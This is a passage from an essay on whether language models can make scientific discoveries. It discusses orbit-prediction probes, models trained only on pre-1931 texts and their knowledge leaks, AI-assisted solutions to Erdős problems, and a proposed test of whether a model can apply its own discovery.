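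They trained new models on ordinary numbers instead, adding noise to the positions so the models learned to cope with small errors. Their data was simpler, with one planet orbiting a sun whose mass never changed. They then used linear probes to test whether the models represented the force and the shape of the ellipse. An R² of 1 means a probe could read the quantity perfectly.

| Earlier positions the model could see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
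|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions, a model has to work out how gravity bends the planet's path. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, the next one is roughly

r₃ = 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)²,

where Δt is the time between positions and a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms carry the planet straight on, so the model needs a to predict the curve. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, which gave better predictions over long stretches.

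This agrees with the earlier finding that training tends to produce a conclusion when it helps with prediction. A model that could see most of an orbit had little need for Newton's law. But Liu and colleagues haven't shown that a transformer can discover the law unaided. They chose a limit of two positions because they knew that Newtonian mechanics needs only two. They also acknowledge that a probe finds only what someone already knows to look for. And they read the force from the model's internal state, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model could use it in a new task.

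Neither experiment shows what the models could have derived in writing, because they were trained on coordinates and couldn't write. Newton himself worked out the connection between Kepler's ellipses and his law on paper, rather than seeing it at a glance.

### Models trained only on old texts

A language model trained only on texts written up to a certain date could, in principle, try to work out a later discovery in writing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving such a model the observations available at the time and some requirements for a consistent theory. The paper also proposes tests in artificial worlds with invented laws, so that nobody could have written about them.

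According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Researchers therefore train models from scratch on old texts, but later knowledge can still get in through a modern introduction to an old book or a misdated document.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used an automatic filter to remove documents whose wording looked too modern, but the model could still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern models also helped to train it for conversation, and Levine and colleagues accept that this influenced its behaviour. Another project, GPT-1900, has a separate version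 trained only on texts from before 1900 because its standard version included some later data, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It asks models about the events and measures how surprising they find descriptions of them, using

surprise = −log₂ p(text) / length of the text in bytes,

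where p(text) is the probability the model gives to the description. Events after the cutoff should be more surprising, and they generally are. But the paper warns that this measure can't rule out leaks. It is easy to see why, since a few stray pages about relativity would hardly change an average over thousands of events, yet they could ruin a test of whether the model can discover relativity.

The 1930 model's reported abilities are modest. Given examples of Python, a programming language invented decades after the model's cutoff, it can write some one-line programs. It also turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest testing such models on inventions like the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935.

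If this model failed to discover relativity, we would learn little, because it is small and much of its training text comes from badly scanned pages. Success without any leaks would be impressive. But if the model needed the observations in its prompt and many pages of reasoning, its success would show that it could derive the theory, not that its weights already contained it.

### Mathematical discoveries in 2025 and 2026

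Mathematics has provided much clearer examples. Many come from the hundreds of open problems left by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems. The model had actually found solutions in published papers that Bloom didn't know about. Matching a problem to a paper that solves it is useful, but other people had already done the mathematics.

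In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra had produced results on ten open mathematics problems. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and it translated the arguments into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, and none of the ten results had been peer-reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported them.

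Announcements like this make it hard to tell what the model contributed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how much people helped. So Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 important Erdős problems still open in August 2026, with no human guidance. Each attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours.

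Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one with a proof after about 16 hours of work and the other with a counterexample after about 15. The other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and other changes, Astra solved three more, but all 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

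For these problems, we know fairly well where the ingredients came from:

- **Weights:** what the models had learned in training. The latest published cutoff date among them is June 2026, before anyone had solved any of the problems.
- **Context:** a statement of the problem in Lean, mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. The models had no internet access.
- **Reasoning:** the proof or counterexample itself.

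Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and models had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Epoch links to the Lean proofs and papers for these solutions, but OpenAI produced them outside Epoch's fixed conditions, so they don't show how often a model succeeds on its own.

A solution to an open problem doesn't necessarily involve a deep new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure. But they call the solutions to three well-known problems a watershed. Patel had asked for new connections between things people already knew, so it would be unfair to dismiss a proof because it combines familiar ideas.

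### What these discoveries answer

Language models now make discoveries, and mathematicians seem to find the models useful. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

Gwern's explanation still has some force, because people chose the Erdős problems and told the models to work on them. These results show that the lack of a discovery can be poor evidence of what a model can find when someone asks the right question and pays for a long search. They don't show that a model would notice a connection for itself, and Patel was asking why a model that had read everything didn't do so.

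The discoveries also don't show that Astra already knew the answers. It found a counterexample to one problem in all six of its attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each. Its weights didn't change between attempts, so it had to find the counterexample again each time, whereas a mathematician would have remembered it. The six successes are strong evidence that Astra can reliably work out the answer, but no evidence that it could have given the answer directly.

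The hours and dollars don't measure how much reasoning the discovery itself needed, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines long in Lean.

### Asking for the result in a new conversation

Problem 1 in Bloom's catalogue, which Astra disproved in two of its four attempts, would make a good test of whether a model can apply its own discovery. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The largest number is a half of 2⁴ in the first example and seven sixteenths of 2⁴ in the second.

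If the conjecture is false, then for any fraction of 2ⁿ we choose, there is a set whose largest number is smaller. Researchers could start a new conversation with the same model, without the disproof in its context, and ask whether the largest number can ever be less than a thousandth of 2ⁿ, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. It takes hardly any reasoning to see that the disproof implies "yes".

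They would also need questions whose answer is no, in case the model tends to say yes. For example, they could ask whether the largest number can stay below 2ⁿ/n however large n becomes. Erdős and Leo Moser proved a result in the 1950s that rules this out.

Next, the researchers would train the model on the new result, leaving out any text that draws these consequences, and ask again. They would need many discoveries and several questions about each.

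| Before training on the result | After training on it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The weights already favoured the conclusion |
| Wrong | Right | The model had to work out the result, but can now apply it directly |
| Wrong | States the result but gets its consequences wrong | The model has stored the result without connecting it to much else |

A right answer before training could still be a guess, because a model may favour whatever mathematicians expected to be true. Researchers should compare a wrong answer after training with the model's direct answers about equally simple consequences of older theorems, as with the new enzyme and the familiar ones.

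The first half of the test requires a model whose training ended before the solution appeared. Epoch warns that published proofs may end up in the training data of later models, so a later model that answers correctly could be repeating what its training data said about Astra's disproof.
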